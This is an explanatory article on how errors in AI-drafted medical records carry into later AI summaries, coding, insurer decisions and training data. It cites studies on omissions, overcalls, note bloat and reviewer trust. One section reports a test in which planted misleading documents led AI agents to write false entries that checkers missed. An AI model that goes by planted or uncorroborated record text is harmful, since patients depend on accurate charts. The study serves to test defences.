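# When AI-written records become the evidence other AI systems judge

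## How one model's text becomes another model's evidence

Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, are now used both to write and to process many documents. One model drafts a doctor's visit note, a resume or a research paper, and another summarises it, scores it or helps decide whether to approve it. When both happen to the same document, the second model uses text written by the first as evidence.

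A *record* here means a document that someone keeps or submits as evidence, such as a visit note, an insurance claim, a resume or a paper. The *writing model* drafts or rewrites the record. The *judging model* reads it and produces a decision, a score or another record. One LLM can fill both roles, and people are usually involved at some point between the writing and the judging.

### One visit note, from the consulting room onward

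Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she gets out of breath on the stairs and takes 25 mg of a blood-pressure drug every day. An ambient scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, is running. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition transcribes it, and an LLM drafts a note from the transcript, sometimes with the patient's earlier chart as context. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart that holds a patient's notes, results, orders and codes. Suppose this patient's draft leaves out the breathlessness and gives the dose as 50 mg, and the doctor signs it.

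Both errors come from a letter by Sorin and Klang (2026) in *AI Scribe Safety*. They argue that a note's errors matter most after a clinician signs it. If the note omits shortness of breath, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it, and the next medication list may repeat a wrong dose.

A month later, a specialist opens the chart and asks for a summary instead of reading every note. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool at UC San Diego Health in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of real charts. They pointed out missing information 46 times and fabricated or wrong information five times. In one case, the summary described a heart valve's narrowing as moderate when the cardiology note had graded it severe. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and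 could take in only a few notes at once, so the counts are a poor guide to current products. But a better summariser would not help the invented patient, because it would accurately reproduce the 50 mg and could not restore a symptom missing from the note.

Software then reads the note and suggests or assigns the standardised codes that go on the insurance claim, as the US Government Accountability Office explains in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026). AI systems also help insurers sort claims and make coverage decisions, often with no person involved, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health-policy research organisation KFF.

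Finally, the note can become training data. Song, Park and colleagues (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 2025) tuned an LLM on 592 past cases from a Seoul hospital's emergency department so that its discharge notes would resemble those of the department's physicians. If the hospital tunes a later model on newer notes, the training data will include text that the first model drafted.

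Each of these links exists somewhere, but Sorin and Klang don't measure how often an error passes through all of them. They call for studies that follow errors from the visit through the signed note to referrals, orders and AI summaries.

### Reading, training and incentives

The invented note influences later models in more than one way, and it helps to keep the ways apart.

The simplest way is **reading**: a judging model takes in the record while it does a task, and any error in the record can enter its output within seconds. The typical result is *error propagation*, in which an error in one record reappears in later records or decisions that draw on it. Hospitals had this problem before LLMs because clinicians copy old text into new notes. An LLM also rewords the text fluently, so a mistake that would have been recognisable as a paste can pass for a new observation.

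**Training** is slower. A developer feeds many records into a later model, and no single document counts for much; what carries over is whatever the documents have in common, including habits of phrasing and of leaving things out. This route tends towards *homogenization*, in which records, or decisions based on them, become more alike than the people or events they describe. (Over repeated rounds of training on model output, researchers speak of model collapse.)

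Records can also become more alike without any training, as soon as several people start from the same draft. In Song and colleagues' experiment, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases unaided, took an hour's break, then edited the model's drafts for the same cases. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, the edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the same physician's unaided note. On a measure of meaning the two figures were much closer, 0.97 and 0.93, so the draft changed the phrasing more than the content. Blinded raters also judged the edited notes more complete, correct and useful than the unaided ones. One of the six physicians stayed about as close to their usual wording as to the draft. The similarity seems to come from sharing a particular draft or product rather than from using AI in general, since O'Kane and colleagues report that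 when different AI scribes processed the same visit, only 35.8% of the statements in their notes were consistent.

**Incentives** can change a record before any model reads it, because applicants, doctors and authors learn what a judging model rewards and write accordingly. *Strategic writing* means wording a record to get a favourable decision from the party or model that will judge it. It may contain no false statements, in which case a search for errors will not find it. KFF notes one such incentive in billing, where AI-made visit records can help providers assign codes that pay higher rates. In hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that judging models tend to favour resumes they wrote themselves, which gives applicants a reason to use the employer's model. They suggest that if this advantage lasted over many hiring rounds, the styles that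 dominant models favour could become entrenched among applicants. This is a projection, but it shows how incentives can also lead to homogenization.

### Counting one witness twice

People keep records because the person making a decision did not see what happened. An insurer's reviewer did not attend the visit and an employer did not watch the applicant's last job, so neither can check a record against the event. They can, however, compare records with each other. Two records that agree are more convincing than one, provided they were produced independently. A court learns more from two witnesses who each saw the accident than from two copies of one witness's statement.

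An example with invented figures shows how much a second, independent note can add. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a patient completed six weeks of physical therapy before it pays for a scan, and starts from even odds. Notes report completed therapy in 90% of cases where the patient completed it and in 10% of cases where the patient did not. One note reporting completed therapy multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If a surgeon then questions the patient afresh and writes a second note that also reports completed therapy, the odds multiply by 9 again, to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

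Now suppose both notes start from one AI draft and nobody asks the patient again. Once the statement is in the draft, it appears in the surgeon's note whether it is true or false, so the second note multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 90%. A reviewer who assumes the notes are independent puts the risk of error at about 1 in 82 when it is 1 in 10. The reviewer may not be able to tell this from the notes, since they have different signatures and perhaps different wording. O'Kane and colleagues point out that a single recording can already generate the visit note, the referral and the patient's letter.

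The second note adds evidence only through the surgeon's checking. If the surgeon catches and deletes a false statement half the time, and never deletes a true one, a false statement ends up in both notes in 5% of cases instead of 10%. The odds become 0.9/0.05, or 18 to 1, and the probability that the statement is true rises to about 95%. If the surgeon catches five false statements in six, the probability reaches 98%, nearly as high as a second witness would make it.

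Human-written records also contain errors and omissions. O'Kane and colleagues cite a finding from nursing that staff left 50.5% of the patient problems they discussed aloud out of the written record. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, since a short note may properly leave things out. But two clinicians who write separately will often make different mistakes, and a reader who sees their notes disagree has a reason to ask why. If both work from the same draft, its mistakes can appear in both notes, and the reader loses that warning. The reader may also be unable to check the notes against the original conversation, because GAO reports that some scribe products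 keep neither the recording nor the transcript.

### The signature as a safeguard

The usual protection is a person who reads the draft and signs it. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, 13 of them directly about the technology, and found that they commonly treat AI text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed and authenticated it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction" because the documents rely so heavily on the review but specify so little about how long it should take or what it should involve. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that in the United States, the physician who signed is liable for a mistake in nearly every scenario, not the vendor.

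Human review does catch errors. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final versions at the University of California, Irvine, and examined 713 edited passages. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and only 7% language style. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how many drafts go through unchanged. For notes made by speech recognition, O'Kane and colleagues cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. When the model in Song and colleagues' experiment recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, five of the six physicians removed them, and the least experienced left them in. This was a single fabrication, which is too little evidence to estimate how often physicians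 catch them.

Reviewers pay less attention when a tool is usually right. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told *Medical Economics* that no human reviewer who has just seen 49 perfect notes will be fully attentive to the fiftieth. Shryock adds that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician read a note before signing it. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 regular users of AI for clinical documents at a hospital in Romania, most of whom used ChatGPT. Respondents estimated that they checked 70% of outputs line by line on average. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less.

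The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more controlled experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond to plausible advice than of error rates in hospitals.

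Omissions are especially hard to catch at sign-off. A reader can check a false statement against memory or another document. To notice an omission, the reader has to already know the missing fact, as O'Kane and colleagues, Kahl and colleagues, and Sorin and Klang all stress.

There is direct evidence that judging models miss omissions more often than added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues, who work at an AI-evaluation company, built 500 pairs of notes that differed only in a single planted flaw, and had eight versions of a judging model score them against the transcript. The versions ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where chance is 50%. These judges ran without extended reasoning, to match the budgets that companies work with. Better procedures help somewhat. One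 method, which listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each in the note, flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones. The weakness extends beyond medicine. Models also did poorly on *AbsenceBench* (2025), a general test that asked them what had been cut from a text, even though they were given the original alongside it.

Whether people share the weakness is less certain. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that human reviewers miss many of both. Timing may matter more, because the doctor who signs the note on the day of the visit can still remember the breathlessness, while later readers have only the note.

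### How common the pairing is

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, found that 28% of US physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. The same share reported using it to summarise charts, up from 12%, so physicians' use of AI to read records has grown faster than their use of it to write them. Use is much higher at some institutions. For example, Shryock reports that about 70% of UCSF physicians use an AI scribe.

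Figures for AI use on the judging side are less precise. KFF cites a survey of 93 US insurers in which 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. Among those selling individual major medical cover, KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for the Kansas legislature, reports that 68% were using or exploring it for prior authorization, an insurer's approval required before a treatment is given. Some of that 68% were only exploring it. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the regulators' own analysis, puts prior authorization systems in production at 29%, compared with 62% for claims adjudication. Machine learning here also includes older statistical tools that do not process prose.

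Xu and colleagues describe the same pairing outside medicine, in hiring, social media moderation and academic publishing, where journals and conferences have begun to try LLM-assisted review. How directly a model judges the text varies widely across these settings. Screening software may rank the resume itself, while an insurer's payment system may work from billing codes and never receive the note behind them. A training run does not judge any document. A finding that models favour their own prose has little bearing on a system that receives only codes, so each case below includes what the model reads and what it decides.

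## Patient charts that AI both writes and reads

In a hospital chart, the judging model usually reads the notes themselves and often writes another note. For example, a model that drafts a discharge summary reads what staff wrote during the stay, and its summary then joins the chart for the next reader. An error spreads this way if it gets into a first note, the signing clinician doesn't correct it during review, and the next reader repeats it in writing. Researchers have studied all three steps, but each on different notes.

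### Errors in the draft

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration recorded five primary care visits with actors as patients, then had 11 AI scribe products and 18 clinicians write notes from the audio. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, gave the notes scores out of 50 based on ten qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. Human notes scored higher in all five cases, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The largest gap, 43.8 points to 20.3, was in a case of acute back pain (HealthDay, 2026). That recording had background noise, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so the gap may reflect noisy rooms more than typical visits. Across all cases, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by 1.0 to 1.2 points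 out of 5.

These were raw drafts, which a clinician edits in practice. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, told Federal Practitioner that nobody had yet studied the edited notes that go into the chart. The human note-takers also had no patient to look after while they wrote. In a small comparison from ordinary outpatient appointments, the AI notes scored higher instead. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' own notes 34.6. The AI notes did better on thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse on accuracy.

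Part of the disagreement may come from the rating scale. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study in which raters used a version of the scale on 220 emergency department notes and barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Fox and colleagues counted errors instead. They ran 142 consultations, most of them from public research collections, through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. One model listed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 177 of the notes (31.3%).

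Some of the surviving errors would be hard for a later reader to recognise because they look like ordinary chart entries. One scribe replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the three products wrote up telephone consultations as though the clinician had examined the patient. Another note listed a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to book it. A model that reads the chart later has no recording to check these entries against.

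None of the products had access to a patient's chart, which might have supplied some of the names, sexes and dates they invented. Excluding all of those invented details lowers the rate to 24.8%. The rate depends much more on how strict the reviewer is. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, using the same model with a lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians who checked small samples accepted nearly all the errors the strict review had upheld, but they also accepted every suspected error it had rejected. Either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to accept whatever is flagged for them.

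Figures from real visits are lower, and they are based on another standard, the opinion of the doctor who was there. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to judge drafts from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. About one in 20 (5.3%) had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if left in, such as a wrong drug dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Physicians made no changes to 143 of the 960 notes with editing data from the vendor. Some of those notes were presumably fine, so this is not the share of errors that got through. The physicians were volunteers, and the product is now more than two years old.

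Users complain of similar problems. For *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 467 written comments from 50,123 visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Of the comments about safety, 18.5% reported wrong drug names, doses or instructions. The comments can't give an error rate, because only 55 of the 470 physicians left any, and a doctor who fixes a mistake has little reason to report it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a British survey of 141 family doctors who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

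### Errors the scribe hears from an interpreter

An AI scribe can also write down a mistake that someone else made during the visit. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five visits in which an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient relied on an interpreter. The interpreter made 20 deliberate errors by omitting, changing or adding information. The researchers played the recordings to two scribe products and checked which errors appeared in the finished notes.

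| Interpreter's errors | Carried into vendor A's notes | Carried into vendor B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 11 of 20 (55%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Omissions | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitutions | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Additions | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Errors in the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Errors in the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The last two rows split the same 20 errors by speaker, and the difference between them is much larger than the difference between vendors. The recordings contained both the original words and the interpreter's version, so the scribes had a second source. They mostly used it when the clinician was speaking. When the clinician said to take Tylenol every six hours and the interpreter said every four, both notes said six. But when a patient described an itchy throat and the interpreter called it burning, both notes recorded it as burning.

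Vendor A's product sometimes recovered the patient's words. In one scenario, the interpreter did not mention a child's wheezing, but the note included it. A clinician who speaks no Spanish could not have recovered that detail, having heard only the interpreter. The same clinician would sign a draft that mentioned a burning throat, because it matched what the interpreter had said.

The interpreter's omissions also turned into false denials in the notes. The clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, the interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having either symptom. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as carried errors; under a narrower definition, the totals fall to 9 and 11. Twenty scripted errors are too few to rank the vendors or to estimate how often errors carry over in real clinics. The researchers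 also saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the speech recognition missed the Spanish or the language model discarded it.

### Note bloat, copied and generated

Sorin and Klang see copy-forward, the copying of old text into new notes, as a precedent for how AI scribe errors spread. Copy-forward also causes *note bloat*, the growth of a chart through repeated or redundant text. Bloat is a problem for models as well as people, because LLMs recover material least reliably from the middle of a long input, and text that is on topic but irrelevant can distract them.

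An AI tool that writes summaries into the chart adds to the bloat. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (November 2026) tested whether this generated text affects a later model more than the same amount of copied human text would. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database of real patient records that predates LLM documentation. The later model, which they call the reader, had to write the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and they used the clinician's own version as the reference.

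The researchers prepared several versions of each chart. In one, they inserted LLM-written summaries of the preceding notes between the existing notes. In others, they inserted the same amount of text in the same places, using problem lists copied from earlier notes, random snippets of earlier notes, or boilerplate with no facts about the patient. The inserted text made up between 5% and 50% of the final chart. At 50%, a 6,000-word chart would grow to 12,000 words.

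At that dose, a judging model gave lower accuracy scores to summaries by the main reader (Google's open-weight Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters) when the chart contained AI summaries than when it contained copied text or boilerplate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scores were 0.47 points lower than with copied snippets, 0.43 lower than with boilerplate and 0.37 lower than with copied problem lists. Copied text and boilerplate mostly left the output close to what the reader produced from the original chart, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

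AI summaries differ from copied text both in their wording and in which facts they select and combine. To separate the two, the researchers had the LLM rewrite each copied problem list in its own words while keeping every finding. Compared with the copied originals, these rephrased notes changed the score on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the reference's word sequence reappears in a summary, by at most 0.07 percentage points. AI summaries lowered it by 0.92 points compared with the rephrased notes at the 50% dose, and lowered rated accuracy by 0.35. The harm therefore came from what the AI summaries contained, and AI phrasing by itself did little.

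All seven readers, from four model families, scored lower on ROUGE-L. One of them had written the inserted summaries, and it did about as well with its own text as the main reader did. Self-preference, the tendency of models acting as judges to favour their own text, had no visible effect on this task.

The effect is modest. Liu and colleagues estimate it at about half the variation between two runs of the same reader on the same chart. At a 10% dose, rated accuracy was slightly higher with AI summaries than with the rephrased notes. It is also unclear how much of the fall represents mistakes. With AI summaries in the chart, the reader wrote longer texts, with about five more claims each at the 50% dose. A smaller share of those claims had support in the clinician's summary, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. The judging model compared each text with the clinician's summary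 and did not see the chart, so it would count a true detail that the clinician left out as unsupported. The prompt for the inserted notes asked for extra supporting detail to fill the length, which may have led the reader to treat minor details as important. If so, a product that writes short summaries would do less damage.

### Possible diagnoses that spread

The same researchers also studied a subtler error, which they call a *diagnostic overcall*. Clinicians keep a list of diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms, but they write down only some of them. An overcall occurs when AI documents an unconfirmed possibility that the record doesn't support and that a clinician would have left out. In the researchers' example, a doctor writes, only because the patient keeps asking, that a cancer is unlikely to have returned. A model may read this as a sign that the doctor is actively considering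 a recurrence.

To see whether a later model repeats such a suspicion, they chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's chart. An LLM first rephrased one passage neutrally to make a control chart, then added the diagnosis to that passage as possible or not yet excluded. The two charts differed only in the added suspicion, so the researchers could attribute any new mention of the diagnosis to it. They counted the suspicion as carried forward when the later model's summary of the altered chart mentioned the diagnosis and its summary of the control chart did not.

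The main reader carried forward 24.6% of diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a gap that could be due to chance. Across the six readers scored, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. No reader stated a suspected diagnosis as confirmed in more than 0.6% of cases.

The two models rated most accurate on the original charts carried forward the most overcalls, and the model rated least accurate carried forward the fewest. This makes sense given the instructions, which told the models to use only the notes and to hedge whatever the notes hedged. A model that repeats "possible pneumonia" from the chart is following those instructions, so a more faithful summary reproduces the chart's errors more often.

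The usual quality measures also failed to detect the problem. The researchers compared summaries of altered and control charts on five measures, including text similarity and ratings by a judging model, across all the readers and both types of diagnosis. Only two of 70 comparisons showed a difference beyond the margin of error, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One hedged phrase hardly changes the score of a whole summary, even if a patient is sent for a scan because of it.

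A clinician on the research team then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered chart. The clinician judged only 14 of the 24 planted suspicions to be genuine overcalls. Most of the others were reasonable given the record, partly because the software had searched for each diagnosis by its official title and a list of synonyms, so it could miss other names. The 24.6% is therefore the rate at which planted suspicions carry forward, reasonable or not. Seven of the 14 genuine overcalls had carried forward, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Seven of 14 is not an estimate of how often genuine overcalls carry forward, because the researchers had picked the sample so that half the pairs contained a carried suspicion.

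The wording of the suspicion seems to matter too. When a second LLM wrote the overcalls, the main reader carried forward only 10.2% of the related ones. The second LLM added five or six words where the first had added 16, and overcalls of similar length spread at similar rates whichever model wrote them. Clinicians do correct such wording in drafts. In Guo and colleagues' sample, about a quarter of the edited passages involved how the note described a diagnosis, and changing how certain it sounded was a common type of edit.

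### When AI rewrites the whole note

In the bloat experiment, the original notes stayed in the chart, so the reader could still find every fact. But a scribe's note replaces the one the clinician would have written, and anything it leaves out may not be recorded anywhere else. Liu, Soni and Nguyen had studied a version of this problem earlier in 2026, in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*. They used three small open-weight models to rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. They then trained the same kind of prediction model on either the originals or the rephrased notes, and tested each model on the same type of notes it was trained on.

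The rephrased notes worked about as well as the originals for predicting death in hospital, predicting readmission within 30 days, and assigning the single broad category that summarises a hospital stay. They did worse on detailed diagnosis coding, in which the model must pick every applicable code from about 8,000. Performance dropped by 4–10% on F1, a score that combines how many of the chosen codes are right with how many of the right codes the model chose. Hospitals bill from codes, so the drop could affect bills as well as care.

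The difference probably comes from how much of a note each task needs. The drugs, test results and plan can all show that a patient is very sick, so a prediction can still be right if several of them are missing, but a code for a minor condition may depend on one sentence.

A check of individual facts supports this. The researchers broke a sample of notes into single claims and had an LLM measure *factual recall* (the share of the original's facts that the rephrased note kept) and *factual precision* (the share of the rephrased note's claims that the original supported). Notes rephrased by Meta's Llama 3.1 had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.59, so the original supported most of their claims, but about two fifths of its facts were missing. For notes of more than 2,000 words, recall fell to 0.31. Mistral's model did much better on long notes, with a recall of 0.72.

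Much of the loss came from giving the model too much text at once. When the researchers split the notes into chunks of about 150 words and had the models rephrase each chunk separately, Llama's recall on long notes rose from 0.31 to 0.79, and most of the gap in diagnosis coding closed. Precision fell from 0.90 to 0.87, because a model given only one chunk sometimes fills in context that is in another. The reduction in omissions seems to outweigh the increase in invented details here, although an invented drug could do more harm than a missing detail.

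The team also had a model rephrase its own output five times in a row. Readmission prediction stayed stable throughout. Diagnosis coding gradually got worse, sometimes by a large margin, but never collapsed.

These results are reassuring about broad predictions, with three reservations. The prediction models were trained on rephrased notes, whereas a hospital's existing software may have been trained on human-written ones. The rephrasing models, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, were far smaller than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers got similar results with two other models but did not test a frontier model. Finally, a scribe works from a conversation rather than from a finished human note, so its omissions may follow a different pattern.

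### Following an error through the chain

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI scribe drafts 1,000 notes and 12% of them, or 120, contain one false statement each. Clinicians catch a third of these errors at signing, which leaves 80 in the charts. A model later summarises each chart and repeats a quarter of the remaining false statements, so 20 summaries are wrong (1,000 × 0.12 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 20).

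The rates at each step are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves the errors in the next summary. But a chart usually has more than one later reader, so the last column of the table assumes that four models summarise each chart over the years, each with the same independent chance of repeating the false statement.

| Invented scenario | In the drafts | Left after signing | In the next summary | In at least one of four summaries |
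|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 120 | 80 | 20 | 55 |
| Scribe makes half as many errors | 60 | 40 | 10 | 27 |
| Clinicians catch two thirds instead of one third | 120 | 40 | 10 | 27 |
| Later models carry an eighth instead of a quarter | 120 | 80 | 10 | 33 |
| All three improvements | 60 | 20 | 2.5 | 8 |

Correcting the note early does more good in the long run than improving a later reader, because a better reader still leaves all 80 false statements in the chart for the next reader to find. But early correction takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

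The steps may also affect one another. If the scribe improves, clinicians may check less carefully. Suppose the scribe makes half as many errors and clinicians catch only a sixth of them. Then 50 false statements stay in the chart, which is fewer than the original 80 but more than the 40 that would remain if clinicians checked as carefully as before. The errors clinicians miss are also probably the plausible ones, which a later model may be especially likely to repeat. In that case the true result would be worse than the one calculated by multiplication.

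Omissions would affect many more summaries. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 drafts leave out an important fact and clinicians again catch a third. The remaining 120 notes would lack that fact, and so would all 120 summaries that a model writes from those notes alone, compared with the 20 summaries that repeat a false statement. Only another source, such as an older note or the patient, can supply the missing fact.

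The starting figures are close to measurements from unrelated settings. The 12% and the 180 omissions resemble what physicians in the Taylor and colleagues pilot reported. The share caught at signing resembles the result of a simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. However, the simulation tested replies to messages rather than visit notes, and the physicians had not just seen the patients.

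The quarter of planted overcalls that the next reader carried forward is the least certain of the three numbers. The researchers wrote these errors into records that predate AI, which gave them a clean baseline but not the mixture of human and generated text in current charts. The database's rules required them to run the models on their own computers, so they used open-weight models. The summaries inserted in the bloat experiment drew only on original notes, not on earlier AI notes, so the experiment could not show whether the damage builds up over several rounds. No published study yet follows real scribe errors after the note is signed.

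Outside medicine, some evidence suggests that a chain of models can reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models answer a general-knowledge question in turn, each given the earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But each later model could compare general-knowledge claims with what it had learned in training, whereas a model can't learn from training whether a particular patient takes 25 mg or 50 mg of a drug.

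### Automatic checks before an agent writes

Hospitals could automatically check any new text before it enters the record. Such checks can be quite good at comparing a summary with its sources. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. A false statement already in the record is harder to catch, because a summary that repeats it agrees with its source.

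In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested that case in October 2026 with six AI agents, models that can look up documents and write entries themselves. The agents included current models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open-weight ones. They worked in a simulated radiology department, where they recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared material for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. Of the 48 invented scenarios, 43 also had a version in which one outside document contained a plausible false statement. In one, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side, although the department's own report had it right. The documents were not AI-written, but an uncaught scribe error would look much the same to an agent.

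With only basic access controls, the agents made at least one high-severity error in 19.4% of attempts. The rate was 14.9% without misleading documents and 25.0% with them. The researchers then added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for instance, whether a cited source existed and was current. The overall rate was then 16.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Adding an LLM checker to the rules brought the rate down to 13.2%, about a third below the original 19.4%, but it was still 17.4% in scenarios with a misleading document.

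The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, and just as often when they got the entry right. Of the false statements they wrote into the record, 58% cited that document as their source, and a rule that requires statements to have a valid source will let those through. Errors fell no further when the researchers replaced the small checking model with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents.

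The checks also stopped a lot of correct work. With both layers in place, only 191 of 595 blocks prevented an error. The agents could revise and resubmit, so their success rate did not fall, but in a hospital each unnecessary block would require another attempt or take some of a person's time. Choosing a different agent made more difference than adding checks. Without the checks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, in 27.1%. A Claude model had helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet some advantage. Because the cases were synthetic and deliberately difficult, none of these rates applies to a real radiology department.

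Eminovic and colleagues suggest that software should flag statements that conflict with another source and have a person confirm them. That would work for the collapsed lung, where the department's own report gave the correct side. It would work less well for a wrong dose in a scribe's note if the referral and every later summary repeated it, because all the documents would agree. Software would first need a record of which documents came from the same draft, which is one argument for marking the source of each passage in the chart.

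## Visit notes that set the bill, and insurers' automated cuts

In the US, a visit note also helps set the bill, through the codes on the insurance claim. If an AI scribe records more than a busy doctor would have typed, the same visit can bring in more money. Some insurers have responded by cutting payments automatically, and descriptions of the best-known programme suggest that it uses the codes, not the note.

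### From the note to the payment

Suppose the patient from the first section, who takes a blood-pressure drug and gets out of breath on the stairs, sees her doctor for 25 minutes. Office visits by established patients have five billing levels. The doctor can choose the level by time, which would make this visit level 3, or by the complexity of the medical decisions.

Complexity has three parts: the patient's problems, the information the doctor had to review and the risk of the treatment. A visit qualifies for a level when at least two parts reach it. Managing a prescription drug counts as moderate risk, which meets level 4 for that part. But one stable chronic illness is a low-complexity problem, so if her blood pressure is under control and there was little to review, the visit stays at level 3. A new symptom with an uncertain outlook, such as her breathlessness, is a moderate-complexity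 problem. Recording it and the doctor's assessment of it therefore raises the level the note supports from 3 to 4.

The practice then sends the insurer a claim with the code for the level, 99213 or 99214, and codes for her diagnoses. The note usually stays in the chart. Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65, assigns each code a number of relative value units (RVUs), which stand for the work and costs involved, and multiplies them by a dollar amount, $33.40 in 2026. AUA, the American Urological Association, lists these national rates:

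| | Level 3 (99213) | Level 4 (99214) |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of decisions | Low | Moderate |
| Time, if the doctor bills by time | 20–29 minutes | 30–39 minutes |
| Doctor's office | 2.85 RVUs, $95.19 | 4.06 RVUs, $135.61 |
| Hospital clinic (physician's fee) | 1.72 RVUs, $57.45 | 2.53 RVUs, $84.50 |

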